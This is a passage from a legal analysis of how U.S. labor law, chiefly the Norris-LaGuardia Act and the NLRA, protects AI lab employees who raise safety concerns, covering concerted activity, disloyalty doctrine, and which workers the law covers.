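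A campaign against a dangerous model therefore does not become a labor dispute just because some of the lab's employees support it. The campaigners could still invoke the First Amendment, but the 1932 Act would give them little protection.

In its open letter, the evaluation team asks the lab to postpone a release, which is a demand about a product, and to hire more testers, which is a demand about the team's own work. Hours and staffing are conditions of employment even on the narrow reading that Roberts rejected, so the letter probably involves a labor dispute. The lab could reply that the team cares mostly about the public and mentioned its own workload for effect, but Roberts considered motive irrelevant.

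### A political protest on the docks

The Court went further in a case where the workers' motive was entirely political. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union intervened in Afghanistan, the International Longshoremen's Association announced that its members would not handle Soviet cargo. The local union in Jacksonville, Florida, refused to load three ships with an acid used in fertilizer, although President Carter's trade restrictions did not yet cover the acid. The employer, whose contract with the union prohibited strikes "for any cause whatsoever," asked for an injunction. It argued that a protest against Soviet foreign policy could not be a labor dispute.

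Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for five justices of the Supreme Court, rejected this argument in *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982). He distinguished the union's dispute with the Soviet Union from its dispute with the employer over whether the contract allowed the men to stop work. The second was plainly a controversy about terms of employment. The Act requires only that a case involve "any" labor dispute, so the union's additional political grievance did not matter.

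Marshall did not want federal judges to decide which of the workers' aims were legitimate, because Congress had passed the Act to stop them from doing that. In 1932, the House soundly defeated Representative Beck's amendment to let judges enjoin political strikes. Marshall also noted that if only economic motives counted, a strike against unreasonably unsafe conditions would not be a labor dispute, a result he called untenable.

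*Jacksonville* may help an engineer whose warning concerns only danger to the public, not her own working conditions. If a lab sues her for breaking a non-disparagement clause, their disagreement is about what a term of her employment allows. On Marshall's reasoning, that disagreement could itself be a labor dispute. If so, the lab would have to satisfy Section 7 before a federal judge could order her to stop talking.

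This is only an inference from the opinion, and a judge would have good reasons to resist it. Marshall was dealing with a union, a collective agreement and a refusal to work. He suggested that the refusal might have been a labor dispute even without the no-strike clause, but he left that question open. If every argument over an individual's contract counted as a labor dispute, a company would have to show that the police could not protect its property before it could stop an engineer from taking trade secrets to a competitor. That requirement makes sense for picketing, but not for trade secret theft.

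Section 4 would also give the engineer only limited protection. It protects publicity about "the existence of, or the facts involved in," a labor dispute, so she could tell reporters that the lab was suing her over the clause. She would find it harder to present her claim that a model could help someone design a pathogen as a fact about her contract.

Workers who are clearly in a labor dispute can still face damages or lose their jobs over their protest. Marshall noted that the employer could still seek damages for breach of the no-strike clause, and that it could discipline or fire the workers if the NLRA did not protect a purely political stoppage. In another 1982 case, the Court held that the union's boycott of Soviet cargo was an illegal secondary boycott, one that puts pressure on companies outside the dispute. Townsend reported in *US dockers liable in Soviet boycott* that the union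 faced heavy damages. An engineer who defeats a lab's request for an injunction could likewise lose her job, and she could owe damages unless Section 3 makes her promise unenforceable.

### Employees and outsiders on company premises

The right to speak on an employer's premises comes from the NLRA, not the 1932 Act, and it is much stronger for employees than for outsiders.

The leading case on employees is the Supreme Court's *Republic Aviation Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945). An aircraft manufacturer prohibited solicitation on its property and enforced the rule against employees who recruited for a union during their lunch hour. It also fired employees for wearing union steward buttons in the plant. The labor board found that both were unfair labor practices, and the Court upheld those findings. It held that firing an employee for soliciting on his own time was unlawful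 even if the employer enforced its rule equally against all solicitors.

Under the rules the labor board developed in this period, an employer may normally forbid solicitation during working time, but not conversations among employees about a union or a shared grievance on their own time, even on its property. Leaflets get slightly less protection, because employees must hand them out both on nonworking time and in nonworking areas. An employer must show special circumstances to justify a stricter rule.

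The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) still applies these rules. On July 2, 2026, it ruled against Amazon after a security guard on Staten Island, New York, stopped an employee from distributing union literature on nonwork time in nonwork areas and confiscated literature (NLRB, 2026).

The five researchers who handle hazardous samples could therefore discuss their protective equipment over lunch at the lab and hand out a leaflet about it in the cafeteria. The lab might be able to show special circumstances for a secure area where staff work with dangerous material, but it would have trouble doing so for the cafeteria.

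An outside advocacy group has no comparable right. In June 1987 a union began trying to organize the 200 employees of a Lechmere store. After the union's full-page newspaper advertisement drew little response, organizers who did not work for the store entered its parking lot and put handbills on the windshields of cars in the corner that employees mostly used. The manager confronted them and said the company allowed no solicitation or leafleting on its property, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Lechmere, Inc. v. NLRB*.

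The labor board and an appeals court sided with the union, but the Supreme Court reversed in January 1992. According to the law firm KMM's *Supreme Court Limits Union Access to Employer Property* (1992), an employer may keep outside organizers off its property if the union has other reasonable ways to reach the employees. An AI safety group would find it very hard to argue that it had no other reasonable way to reach lab staff, since it can contact them online or wait for them on a public sidewalk, like the one where the Alliance's picket stood in 1936. A lab can exclude the group from its lobby and parking lot even if a federal judge could not stop the same people from picketing outside.

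### Company email

Employees have a right to talk in the cafeteria, but the labor board has changed its mind several times about whether they may use the company's computers. Verdict's *Labor Board Wrongly Rejects Employee Access to Company Email for Organizational Purposes* (2020) attributes the reversals to changes of party in the White House. In 2007 the board held, by three votes to two, that employees had no right to use company email for concerted activity. It reversed itself in 2014, again by three to two, and returned to the earlier rule in 2019 by three to one.

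*Caesars Entertainment* (2019) involved the Rio, a Las Vegas casino hotel with about 3,000 employees. Its handbook prohibited them from using computer resources to send "chain letters or other forms of non-business information." The NLRB majority upheld this rule, comparing an email system to a bulletin board, photocopier or telephone, all of which an employer may reserve for business. The majority thought *Republic Aviation* was about people talking face to face, when anyone can see who is on a break and who is working. With email, an employee may write a message at lunch that a colleague opens in the middle of a shift.

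The majority also thought that employees no longer needed company email to organize, since they could meet at work and most had smartphones and personal accounts. It cited a pre-pandemic figure that only 3.4 percent of the workforce worked from home at least half the time. Its argument is weaker for a team whose members rarely see one another.

The decision has two exceptions. *Board Restores Employers' Right to Restrict Use of Email*, the board's announcement, stresses that an employer may not discriminate against union messages or other protected communications. An employer may also have to open its email system if employees have no other reasonable way to communicate with one another. The board expected such cases to be rare, and it did not decide whether the second exception covers technology other than email.

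No later decision appears to have overruled *Caesars*, so it seems to remain the law as of December 2026. The board is unlikely to overrule it soon. By early 2026, the board again had enough members to decide cases, but not the three-vote majority it needs to overturn precedent, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins' *The Practical NLRB Advisor* (2026). The email rule could still change under another administration, given its history.

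### A warning on a lab's internal chat

Suppose an engineer on the evaluation team uses her break to post on the lab's internal chat that the team is too tired to test the new model properly. She asks colleagues to join her in requesting more staff. An administrator deletes the message under a rule that reserves the chat for company business.

The 1932 Act doesn't help her, because it limits what courts may do and the lab could delete the message without one. Under the NLRA, the rule itself is probably lawful. *Caesars* covers an employer's information technology in general, and nothing in the decision suggests that employees have more right to use a chat system than email.

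Her best argument is probably discrimination. If the lab lets staff use the chat to organize football games and sell furniture but deletes a complaint about workload, it does not seem to be enforcing a business-only rule. She would need to show that the lab singled out protected messages, so screenshots of what it left up could be important evidence. She could also argue that her message was company business, since her job is to judge whether the tests are adequate. But presenting the message as ordinary work may make it look less like employees acting together for their own benefit.

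The exception for employees with no other means of communication probably would not apply if the team shares an office. It is more plausible for a team spread over several countries, but the lab would answer that the team members all have phones and personal email. She would also have to persuade the board to extend the exception to chat.

The lab might instead leave the message up and fire people for what they wrote. A recent case about Vermont Information Processing, a software company, is more useful here than *Caesars*, which does not settle that situation. One employee created a spreadsheet where colleagues could share their salaries. Within 90 minutes of discovering it, management disabled his account, fired him and took the spreadsheet down. The company later fired three others who had discussed the spreadsheet and his dismissal in online chats.

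In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the labor board's ruling that the first dismissal was unlawful, according to the NLRB's weekly summary (2026). The court also saw the colleagues' discussion of that dismissal as an extension of their work on the spreadsheet. But it did not uphold the ruling for the three colleagues, because the board had also relied on their chats about "workplace conditions," which the complaint did not cover. Lab employees in the same position would want the complaint to list every message they believe got them fired.

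A message that mentions only the model would have a more basic problem, because the NLRA protects concerted activity only when its purpose is mutual aid or protection. In April 2026 the labor board upheld the dismissal of an employee of the Korean Resource Center over an email about one of its projects. Bloomberg Law reported that the email counted as concerted activity, but that the board found he had not written it for the mutual aid and protection of his coworkers and would have lost protection anyway because of its language.

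## Which safety concerns count as protected activity

The NLRA protects a lab employee who raises a safety concern only if her activity is concerted and its purpose is mutual aid or protection. Even then, she can lose the protection by acting improperly, for instance by lying.

### Speaking alone

Two engineers who write to their managers together are engaged in concerted activity. The law has gone back and forth on whether an engineer who speaks alone is too. In *Alleluia Cushion* (1975), the labor board held that one employee's complaints about workplace safety were concerted even though no coworker had openly supported him. It reasoned that safety matters to everyone at work and assumed his coworkers agreed unless they said otherwise.

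The board gave up that assumption in *Meyers Industries* (1984), where a driver had refused to drive an unsafe vehicle. It held that concerted activity must be "engaged in with or on the authority of other employees," and found that the driver had acted only for himself. The same year, the Supreme Court sided with another driver who had refused to drive an unsafe truck, but whose union contract gave him the right to refuse. An engineer at a lab with no union contract can't invoke such a right.

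In 1986, after an appeals court told it to reconsider *Meyers*, the board kept its definition but explained that a lone employee can meet it by trying to get her coworkers to act or by taking to management a complaint that the group really shares.

*Miller Plastic Products Inc v. NLRB* (2025), a decision by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how little group support a safety complaint may need to count as protected activity. Ronald Vincer worked at a Pennsylvania plastics plant with about thirty employees. At an all-staff meeting on March 16, 2020, he objected that the company lacked proper COVID-19 precautions and that people should not be working. A week later he asked the chief operating officer about the rules for employees returning after a possible exposure. He also urged a coworker with health problems to speak to management. The company fired him on March 24.

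The court upheld the board's finding that Vincer's activity was concerted, even though nobody had authorized him to speak for them, he complained more than his coworkers did, and no significant group action followed. It did so largely because several other people at the meeting had also doubted that the company should stay open. The court warned that "mere griping" doesn't count as concerted activity, even in front of an audience. It also told the board to reconsider evidence that the company would have fired Vincer anyway.

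The board's August 2023 ruling for Vincer had overruled *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), which listed five factors for judging a remark at a meeting, such as whether the speaker complained about the effect on coworkers or only on himself. The NLRB said in *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity* that whether an employee's activity was concerted would again depend on all the evidence.

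A future board could reverse this. The law firm Thompson Coburn wrote in *Employer-Friendly NLRB Change Seemingly on the Horizon* (April 2026) that the board's Biden-era decisions remained good law, but that the board seemed willing to revisit some of them once it had a three-member majority. A reversal might not matter much to someone like Vincer. All three board members who heard his case thought he would have won under *Alstate* too, and the Third Circuit treated the five factors as relevant but not essential.

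The court also cited a 2016 case, *MCPc*, with facts close to what might happen at an AI lab. Over lunch at a team-building event, an employee complained to a manager about his long hours and said the company needed more engineers. He argued that it could afford them because it was paying a newly hired executive a high salary. Others at the lunch agreed with him, and the court held that his complaint was concerted.

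An engineer who says at a staff meeting that six people are too few to test the next model properly would have a similar case, especially if her teammates speak up. If she instead reported the model to a regulator without mentioning it to any colleague, she probably wouldn't have a case, because she would have to show that she was pursuing a complaint her colleagues shared or trying to get them to act.

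### Improving their lot as employees

Employees who protest together against danger or discomfort at work are clearly acting for mutual aid or protection. In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), eight employees without a union worked in a cold machine shop, and several had complained about it individually. On an extraordinarily cold day, seven of them walked out, and the company fired them for leaving without the foreman's permission. The labor board found the dismissals unlawful and ordered the company to reinstate the men with back pay. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the board's finding. The five researchers with inadequate protective equipment could rely on this decision even without a union.

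Employees may also look for help outside the company. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978) concerned a newsletter that a union wanted to hand out at a paper products plant in Texas. One part asked employees to write to their legislators and oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law to its constitution. Another criticized the President for vetoing an increase in the federal minimum wage and urged employees to register to vote. The company argued that the NLRA protects only disputes over matters an employer can change, and does not cover political activity.

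The Court ruled for the employees by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that they may try to improve their working conditions, "or otherwise improve their lot as employees," through government agencies, courts and legislatures. They may also act in support of employees of other companies. The plant's employees already earned more than the vetoed minimum, but Powell accepted the board's view that the minimum wage influences pay more generally.

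Powell traced the NLRA's wording to the 1932 Act and quoted a Senate report from that year on workers' right to act jointly on matters including "the welfare of labor generally." This history helps lab employees who rely on the catch-all clause, because it suggests Congress was thinking of more than union membership and bargaining.

But in *Eastex*, Powell also assumed that at some point an activity has so little to do with employees' interests as employees that the NLRA no longer protects it. He left the labor board to determine that limit case by case. Lab staff who lobby for a law against retaliation are probably well within the limit, since the law would protect them at work. Staff who lobby for a ban on releasing certain models are much closer to the limit and may be past it.

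### Danger to other people

In early July 2002, a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, became dangerously hot. The older part of the building had no central air-conditioning, and the home sent four residents to the hospital in four days. On July 4 Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, felt ill and asked to go home, but her supervisor said no one could leave. Later that afternoon Carol Gunnersen, the nurse in charge, dialed the state's Patient Care Hotline and tossed Reed the phone. Reed pretended to be a resident's relative and said that the staff had no water, several residents were dehydrated and she was very hot. The home suspended both women and then fired Reed.

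In *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the NLRB ruled for the nursing home by three votes to two. The majority agreed that the women had acted together, but found that they had done so for the residents and not for themselves. Gunnersen had testified that the call "wasn't for working conditions." The majority also thought it significant that Reed had called a patient-care hotline and hidden that she was an employee. It commended both women and suggested that they might have a claim under a state whistleblower statute.

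Ronald Meisburg, one of the three, wrote separately that the NLRA "is not a general whistleblowers' statute." He compared the residents' well-being to a factory's product. He argued that factory workers may care a great deal about the goods they make, but the nature of those goods is not one of their working conditions. This comparison weakens AI lab employees' case for protection, because an AI model actually is a product.

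The majority's account of the call seems harsh. Reed complained about the lack of water for staff, and she was suffering from the same heat as the residents. The two dissenters pointed out that the heat had also changed the staff's work, because supervisors had told them to give residents extra fluids. They argued that the women's motive was irrelevant if the purpose of the call was to get relief from conditions that affected their jobs. The majority replied that the objective facts supported the same conclusion as the testimony.

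Employees often worry about themselves and the public at the same time, as school bus drivers did in Belchertown, Massachusetts. In January 2003, Five Star submitted the lowest bid for the school district's next bus contract, nearly $300,000 below the existing one. At a union meeting, drivers for the current contractor discussed what the bid might mean for their pay and heard about mechanical problems and past safety incidents at Five Star. The district soon received fifteen letters from drivers. Five Star won the contract anyway and rejected eleven drivers' job applications solely because they had written critical letters.

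The labor board sorted these eleven drivers by what their letters were mainly about. It ruled for six who had written primarily about pay, benefits and working conditions, although some of them had also mentioned child safety. It ruled against the other five because their letters either didn't raise shared concerns about employment or mainly disparaged Five Star. The First Circuit upheld the ruling for the six in *Five Star Transportation, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2008), calling it a close case and deferring to the board's distinction.

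Each driver had written separately, but the court held that the letters were concerted because the union had urged the drivers to write and given them a sample letter. The law also required that Five Star knew the drivers were acting as a group, and the similarity of the letters was good evidence that it did. Lab employees who each write to the company's directors after a staff meeting could also argue that their letters were concerted.

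The decision also suggests that a letter from lab staff can mention danger to the public without losing protection, as long as it is mainly about their work. A letter mainly about danger to the public probably wouldn't be protected, even if it included a sentence about long hours.

### When safety is the job

Members of an evaluation team could reply that Meisburg's comparison doesn't fit them, because their job is to find out whether a model is dangerous. If the lab halves the testing period, the public faces a greater risk and the team works longer hours, so a complaint about either the risk or the hours is to some extent a complaint about both.

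The cases support this reply best when the complaint is about workload. Even the *Orchard Park* majority accepted an earlier ruling in favor of nurses at Misericordia Hospital who had complained about staffing levels and patient loads. It added that Reed and Gunnersen might have won if they had complained that their own thirst kept them from looking after residents. In *NLRB v. Maine Coast Regional Health Facilities*, an employee lost her job after writing to a local newspaper about understaffing at her facility. The First Circuit took a broad view of her rights, according to JD Supra.

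There is also some support for treating complaints about resources as protected. In *Parr Lance* (1982), an ambulance driver and an emergency medical technician refused to operate an ambulance that lacked necessary equipment. The labor board ruled for them, and an appeals court agreed, reasoning that missing equipment affects the crew's own working conditions as well as the patient. Evaluators who lack the computing power to run their tests could make a similar argument.

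But the ambulance crew had more at stake personally than most AI evaluators do. The state could revoke a technician's certification for failing to perform a procedure, and a patient could sue. AI evaluators generally have no license to lose. The court also distinguished an ambulance driver who cares for patients from a mechanic who services the ambulance, and an evaluator who never meets the people a model might harm seems closer to the mechanic.

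Professional duties are a weaker basis. In *Misericordia*, a head nurse helped write a critical report to an accreditation body. Her profession's code required her to work for better care, and following the code was a condition of her job. A lab's safety policy might similarly require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities. However, in *Orchard Park*, a notice in the nursing home required staff to report mistreatment of patients, and the dissenters could not persuade the majority that this made the call part of the women's working conditions.

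Fear of reprisal helps employees claim protection only if reprisal is what they are complaining about. A warning about a model doesn't become an employment matter just because the lab fired the engineer who gave it. The *Orchard Park* majority rejected the argument that it does, saying the dissenters had "confused conduct with penalty." But if a team asks the lab to promise that it won't dismiss anyone for reporting bad test results, the request is about job security, which is plainly a condition of employment.

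The dissenters also quoted the law professor Cynthia Estlund, who argued much more broadly that the NLRA should protect employees who join together to express concerns about how their work and their company "affect the world." In her view, people want more from work than pay, and many professionals have ethical duties that go beyond loyalty to an employer. If the board adopted this reading, the NLRA would protect most joint warnings by AI lab employees. But the majority in *Orchard Park* took a narrower view, and Estlund's reading is hard to reconcile with the limit in *Eastex*.

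Much therefore depends on how employees describe the problem. A school bus driver and some of her colleagues complained to management for months about students who kicked, pushed and spat at drivers. The company fired her after she described the students' behavior and the hazards to drivers in a television interview. The labor board concluded that she was engaged in protected concerted activity, and the case settled just before trial, according to the NLRB's *Cincinnati, Ohio*. Unruly students on a moving bus also endanger other children, but she had spoken about the drivers, so she did not have the problem that Reed and Gunnersen had.

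An evaluation team can use the same approach if it truthfully says that it has too few people and too little time to do its job. But if it has had plenty of both and concludes that the model is too dangerous to release, it is criticizing the product rather than the team's own working conditions.

### Criticizing the product in public

Employees acting together for their own benefit can still lose protection because of what they say. In August 1949, after contract negotiations broke down, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets asking whether Charlotte was a "second-class city." According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the leaflets attacked the station's programs but did not mention the union or the dispute. The station fired the technicians responsible.

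In *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), which lawyers usually call *Jefferson Standard* after the employer, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firing of technicians who had sharply and publicly attacked the quality of the company's product while it was still paying them. The NLRA does not let the labor board reinstate someone fired "for cause," and the Court considered disloyalty as basic a cause as any.

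Mentioning the dispute might have helped them keep their jobs. Under the labor board's later test, an appeal to outsiders stays protected if it shows a connection to an ongoing dispute between employees and their employer, and if it isn't "so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" as to lose that protection. The *Five Star* drivers passed this test, partly because they had written only to the school district and not to the public.

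Employees at ten Jimmy John's sandwich shops in the Minneapolis area made their dispute with MikLin, the company that ran the shops, clear. MikLin gave them no paid sick leave and told them to find their own replacements when they were ill. In early 2011, union supporters designed a poster with two identical pictures of a sandwich, one captioned as made by a healthy worker and the other as made by a sick worker. They asked readers whether they could tell the difference, and wrote that the workers got no paid sick days and couldn't even call in sick.

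The employees sent the poster to more than a hundred media contacts and threatened to put up thousands of copies. MikLin then relaxed its attendance rules but did not offer paid sick leave. On March 20 the union supporters put up posters near the shops, with the vice president's phone number on them. He received calls for almost a month from people who thought the food was unsafe. MikLin fired six employees and gave three others written warnings.

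The labor board ruled for the employees in 2014 because they sincerely wanted sick leave and had no malicious motive. A majority of the Eighth Circuit judges rejected this part of the ruling in *MikLin Enterprises, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2017). They accepted that the posters were connected to the campaign for sick leave, but they thought the main issue was whether the employees had criticized the company's labor practices or disparaged its product, rather than what their motive was. They reasoned that customers who stay away because a company treats its workers badly can return when the dispute ends, whereas a fear of contaminated food lasts longer. They also found the posters misleading, since MikLin did not let people with flu symptoms work.

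*Labor Law* (2018), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argued that the Eighth Circuit had misinterpreted disloyalty in *MikLin* and undermined one of the NLRA's main purposes, equalizing bargaining power. The D.C. Circuit had taken a different view of *Jefferson Standard* in 2016, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2017) described the appeals courts as split. The Eighth Circuit's distinction is also hard to apply to MikLin itself, because the company's sick leave policy was both a labor practice and the reason customers might worry about their food. The employees could hardly have explained the policy without raising that worry.

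Lab employees have the same difficulty. Suppose an evaluation team tells the press that it had too little time to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team is complaining about its working conditions, but readers will mostly remember the weapon risk. Under *MikLin*, the lab could argue that the damage to its reputation would long outlast the labor dispute.

Leaving out the working conditions would be worse, because the team would then probably fail the test in *Orchard Park*. Its safest course is to keep the statement accurate, put the staffing complaint first and say no more about the model than necessary. The team may not get to choose judges who disagree with *MikLin*, because an employer that loses before the labor board can appeal in any circuit where it does business. For a large AI lab, that might include the Eighth Circuit.

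Employees who deliberately lie are likely to lose their case in any forum. According to the law firm KMM (2006), the labor board in 2006 upheld the dismissal of TNT Logistics truck drivers who had sent the company's major client a letter accusing management of forcing employees to falsify records. The letter included maliciously false statements. The standard is knowing or reckless falsehood, so the team should not lose its protection over an honest mistake about a test result.

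### Six disclosures at an AI lab

The table applies these tests to six disclosures. It assumes that the people involved are employees under the NLRA, which excludes supervisors, among others.

| Disclosure | Concerted? | For mutual aid or protection? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone engineer warns a regulator about a dangerous model | Probably not, unless colleagues share the complaint or she wants them to act | Probably not, if the danger is only to the public | Unprotected |
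| A team protests a shortened testing period | Yes | Yes, if the protest is mainly about workload or staffing | Probably protected |
| Staff object to a gag term | Yes, if they act together | Yes, because the term is a condition of employment | Protected |
| Staff sign a joint letter about catastrophic risk | Yes | Only so far as they also seek something for themselves as employees | Uncertain |
| An employee leaks details of a model | Usually not | Usually not | Unprotected |
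| Staff complain about a hazard in the building | Yes, if they act together or one speaks for others | Yes | Protected |

An employee who reports a building hazard entirely on her own could lose for the same reason as the driver in *Meyers*, but she could turn to the Occupational Safety and Health Act instead. The advocacy group Encode, in *Whistleblower Protections*, lists it among the laws that protect employees who report workplace health and safety violations. The Act would not obviously help the engineer who warns a regulator about a model, since the danger is not to people at the lab.

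The leak is the weakest of the six cases because one person usually does it in secret, and a model's design rarely has much to do with working conditions. The lab may also have a trade-secret claim. Encode advises AI staff to use authorized channels, such as a confidential submission to a government agency or a report through an attorney, and to check whether the law restricts what they want to disclose. Employees who tell a reporter how many hours they work have a much stronger claim to protection, even if the lab considers the figure confidential.

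Objecting to a gag clause may be the least risky way for lab staff to raise safety concerns together. They can tell management that their non-disparagement clause stops them from discussing their workload, their equipment or how the lab treats people who report problems, without having to show that any model is dangerous or criticize the product. This is criticism of a labor practice, which even the *MikLin* majority would allow.

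The joint letter is the hardest to judge. A real example is the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, signed by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) quotes the signers' complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity."

The signers clearly acted together, and under *Eastex* it doesn't matter that they worked for different companies. Their purpose is more debatable. A lab could argue that they wanted to protect the public, just as Reed and Gunnersen wanted to protect the residents. But Reed and Gunnersen had asked the state to inspect a nursing home, while the signers were asking for a right of their own, to speak about their work without punishment, which would have changed their terms of employment.

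The current employees who signed would probably have had a reasonable claim if a lab had fired them for demanding this right, but a weaker one if it had fired them for what they said about the risks. Under *Five Star*, the labor board would ask whether the letter was mainly about the right or the risks. It might also consider the signers' stated reasons, as it did in *Orchard Park*, so an employee who testified that she had signed only for the sake of humanity could weaken her case.

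## Which lab workers are covered

The tests for protected activity matter only for people the NLRA counts as employees. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* covers "any employee" except supervisors, independent contractors, people whose employer is subject to the separate labor law for railroads and airlines, and a few groups irrelevant to AI labs, such as farm workers. The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees. If someone in an excluded group signs a joint letter with protected colleagues, the lab can usually fire her for it without violating the NLRA.

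### Supervisors

In 1947 the Supreme Court held in *Packard Motor Car* that the NLRA covered supervisors. Congress amended the statute the same year to exclude them. A supervisor is anyone with authority to take, or effectively recommend, at least one of twelve actions toward other employees, including hiring, firing, promoting, disciplining, assigning and "responsibly" directing them. The supervisor must use independent judgment in doing so and act in the employer's interest.

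The NLRB defined the vaguest of these terms in *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006), a case about hospital charge nurses, who oversaw a unit during their shift. To "assign" is to give someone a place or time to work, or significant overall duties. For example, giving a store clerk the job of restocking shelves is an assignment, but telling him to restock the toasters before the coffeemakers is not. To direct people "responsibly," someone must have the power to correct their work and must face consequences if it goes badly. Judgment isn't independent if detailed instructions dictate the result, or if the choice is routine, such as dividing the work evenly.

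The board found that the hospital's twelve permanent charge nurses were supervisors. The dissenters warned that the new definition of "assign" could exclude almost all staff nurses from the NLRA. The majority replied that it would not start from a preferred result and work backward.

The labor board reached the opposite result in two companion cases, which involved nurses at another facility and lead workers at a window and door manufacturer. According to the law firm Littler, most of the nurses' instructions to nursing assistants were requests, and the employer could not show that the nurses were accountable for the assistants' work.

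A research engineer who manages no one is therefore covered. Her salary and doctorate make no difference, because the NLRA expressly treats professionals as employees. Directing a team of AI agents does not make her a supervisor, since the definition requires authority over other employees. But a professional who is also a supervisor loses protection, as Shanbhag (2002) noted. Her judgment in directing other employees can make her a supervisor even if it is technical, because the Supreme Court held in *Kentucky River* (2001) that the degree of discretion matters, not the kind.

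A safety lead who assigns work to four people may or may not count as a supervisor. If she decides that one tester will spend the next three months on biological weapons and another on cyberattacks, because of what each does best, she is probably a supervisor. If her manager makes those decisions and she only chooses which test to run first, she probably isn't. The lab has to prove that she is a supervisor, and her job title isn't enough to prove it.

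If the whole team signs a letter and the lead counts as a supervisor, the four testers keep their protection, but the lab could lawfully fire her as an example to them. She would have a claim only in unusual circumstances. For instance, under the labor board's decision in *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982), an employer may not fire a supervisor for refusing to commit an unfair labor practice, such as punishing her team for a protected letter.

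The NLRA probably would not have helped Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, if he had authority over other engineers. He rose to a key leadership role within months of joining, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present to company leaders on AI safety. He sued in June 2026 under California law.

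### People who shape policy

The NLRA does not mention managers, but in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about an aerospace company's parts buyers, the Supreme Court held that Congress had meant to exclude employees who make management policy or use real discretion in carrying it out. The labor board had wanted to exclude only those whose work involved labor relations.

The Court applied this to professors in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), holding by five votes to four that the full-time faculty were managerial employees. The faculty effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and which students it admitted. The Court compared these to a business's decisions about what to produce and which customers to serve.

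*Yeshiva* could count against AI researchers whose findings can determine whether a lab releases a model. But the Court also said that professionals remain employees if they make decisions only as part of their routine duties on projects they are assigned, and gave engineers who lead project teams as an example.

A researcher might help write the lab's risk policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. If she drafts the chapter on biological risk and executives rewrite it as they like, she is supplying expertise, and the NLRA should cover her. If she sits on a committee and executives nearly always follow its advice to delay a release, she looks more like the professors in NLRB v. Yeshiva University, whom the Supreme Court held to be managerial employees excluded from the Act.

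Again the lab must prove that the exclusion applies. This could be awkward if its executives ignored a researcher's warning, because she can cite that as evidence that she did not make policy. California's AI law does almost the opposite of the exclusion, protecting staff because they are responsible for assessing or managing serious risks.

### Contractors

Labs also hire freelancers, for example to probe a model for dangerous behavior before release. The NLRB's current test for whether contractors count as employees comes from *Atlanta Opera* (2023), where the board found that an opera company's makeup artists, wig artists and hairstylists were employees. The test weighs traditional common-law factors, including who controls the work, who supplies the tools and how long the job lasts. The board rejected its earlier approach in *SuperShuttle*, which had put the worker's opportunity for profit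 or loss above the other factors.

Under this test, a chemist who tests a model for five months on the lab's computers, for hourly pay and on the lab's schedule, is probably an employee, whatever her contract calls her. A consultant who tests models for several labs and sets her own prices is probably not an employee. People who label data for an outside firm are usually that firm's employees, so the NLRA can cover them too if they work in the United States.

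*Atlanta Opera* appears to remain the law as of December 2026, but its future is uncertain. The D.C. Circuit, where any employer can appeal, has twice rejected the standard that the decision restored, according to JD Supra.

The board could also reverse its own decisions. The appointment of James Macy on August 17, 2026, gave it the third vote it needs to overturn precedent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). Nine days later, in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed the decisions she wanted the board to reconsider. The list includes *Miller Plastic*, the ruling on when one employee's complaint is concerted, but not *Atlanta Opera*.

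Carey wrote that her list was incomplete. The new majority's first reversal, in September, concerned employees' outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Workers are nervous even about decisions she left out. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, published on December 5, describes one of these, a 2016 ruling on student workers at private universities, as under threat.

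### Who can use the 1932 Act

The NLRA defines a labor dispute almost as broadly as the 1932 Act does, but it gives rights only to employees. The 1932 Act limits what a federal court may do, so it can protect people the NLRA excludes, as it did the New Negro Alliance.

In 2022 the First Circuit held that a group of Puerto Rican jockeys who had refused to race over pay could be in a labor dispute even if they were independent contractors, because they were arguing about the price of their own labor. The fishermen in *Columbia River Packers*, by contrast, had been arguing about the sale of fish.

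It is less clear whether the 1932 Act covers supervisors and managers. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the question, and lower-court rulings on it seem scarce. The Act's wording favors covering them. When Congress removed supervisors from the NLRA in 1947, it did not change the 1932 Act's definition of a labor dispute. The promises listed in Section 3 are between a company and an "employee or prospective employee," but the catch-all clause has no such restriction.

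A lab would probably rely on another part of the 1947 amendments, which says that no employer has to treat supervisors as employees under any law "relating to collective bargaining." In *Beasley v. Food Fair* (1974), the Supreme Court used this provision to reject a claim under a North Carolina statute by supervisors who had lost their jobs after joining a union. The safety lead could answer that defending herself against a lawsuit doesn't require the lab to bargain with her or treat her as an employee.

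That seems a fair answer, but she would still have to connect her promise to the policy in Section 2, which Congress wrote for workers too weak to bargain alone. A judge may doubt that a highly paid head of safety is such a worker.

### People who have left

Many warnings about AI come from people who have already resigned, and the NLRA covers some of them. If a lab fires an engineer for protected activity, she remains an employee under the statute until she finds regular and substantially equivalent work.

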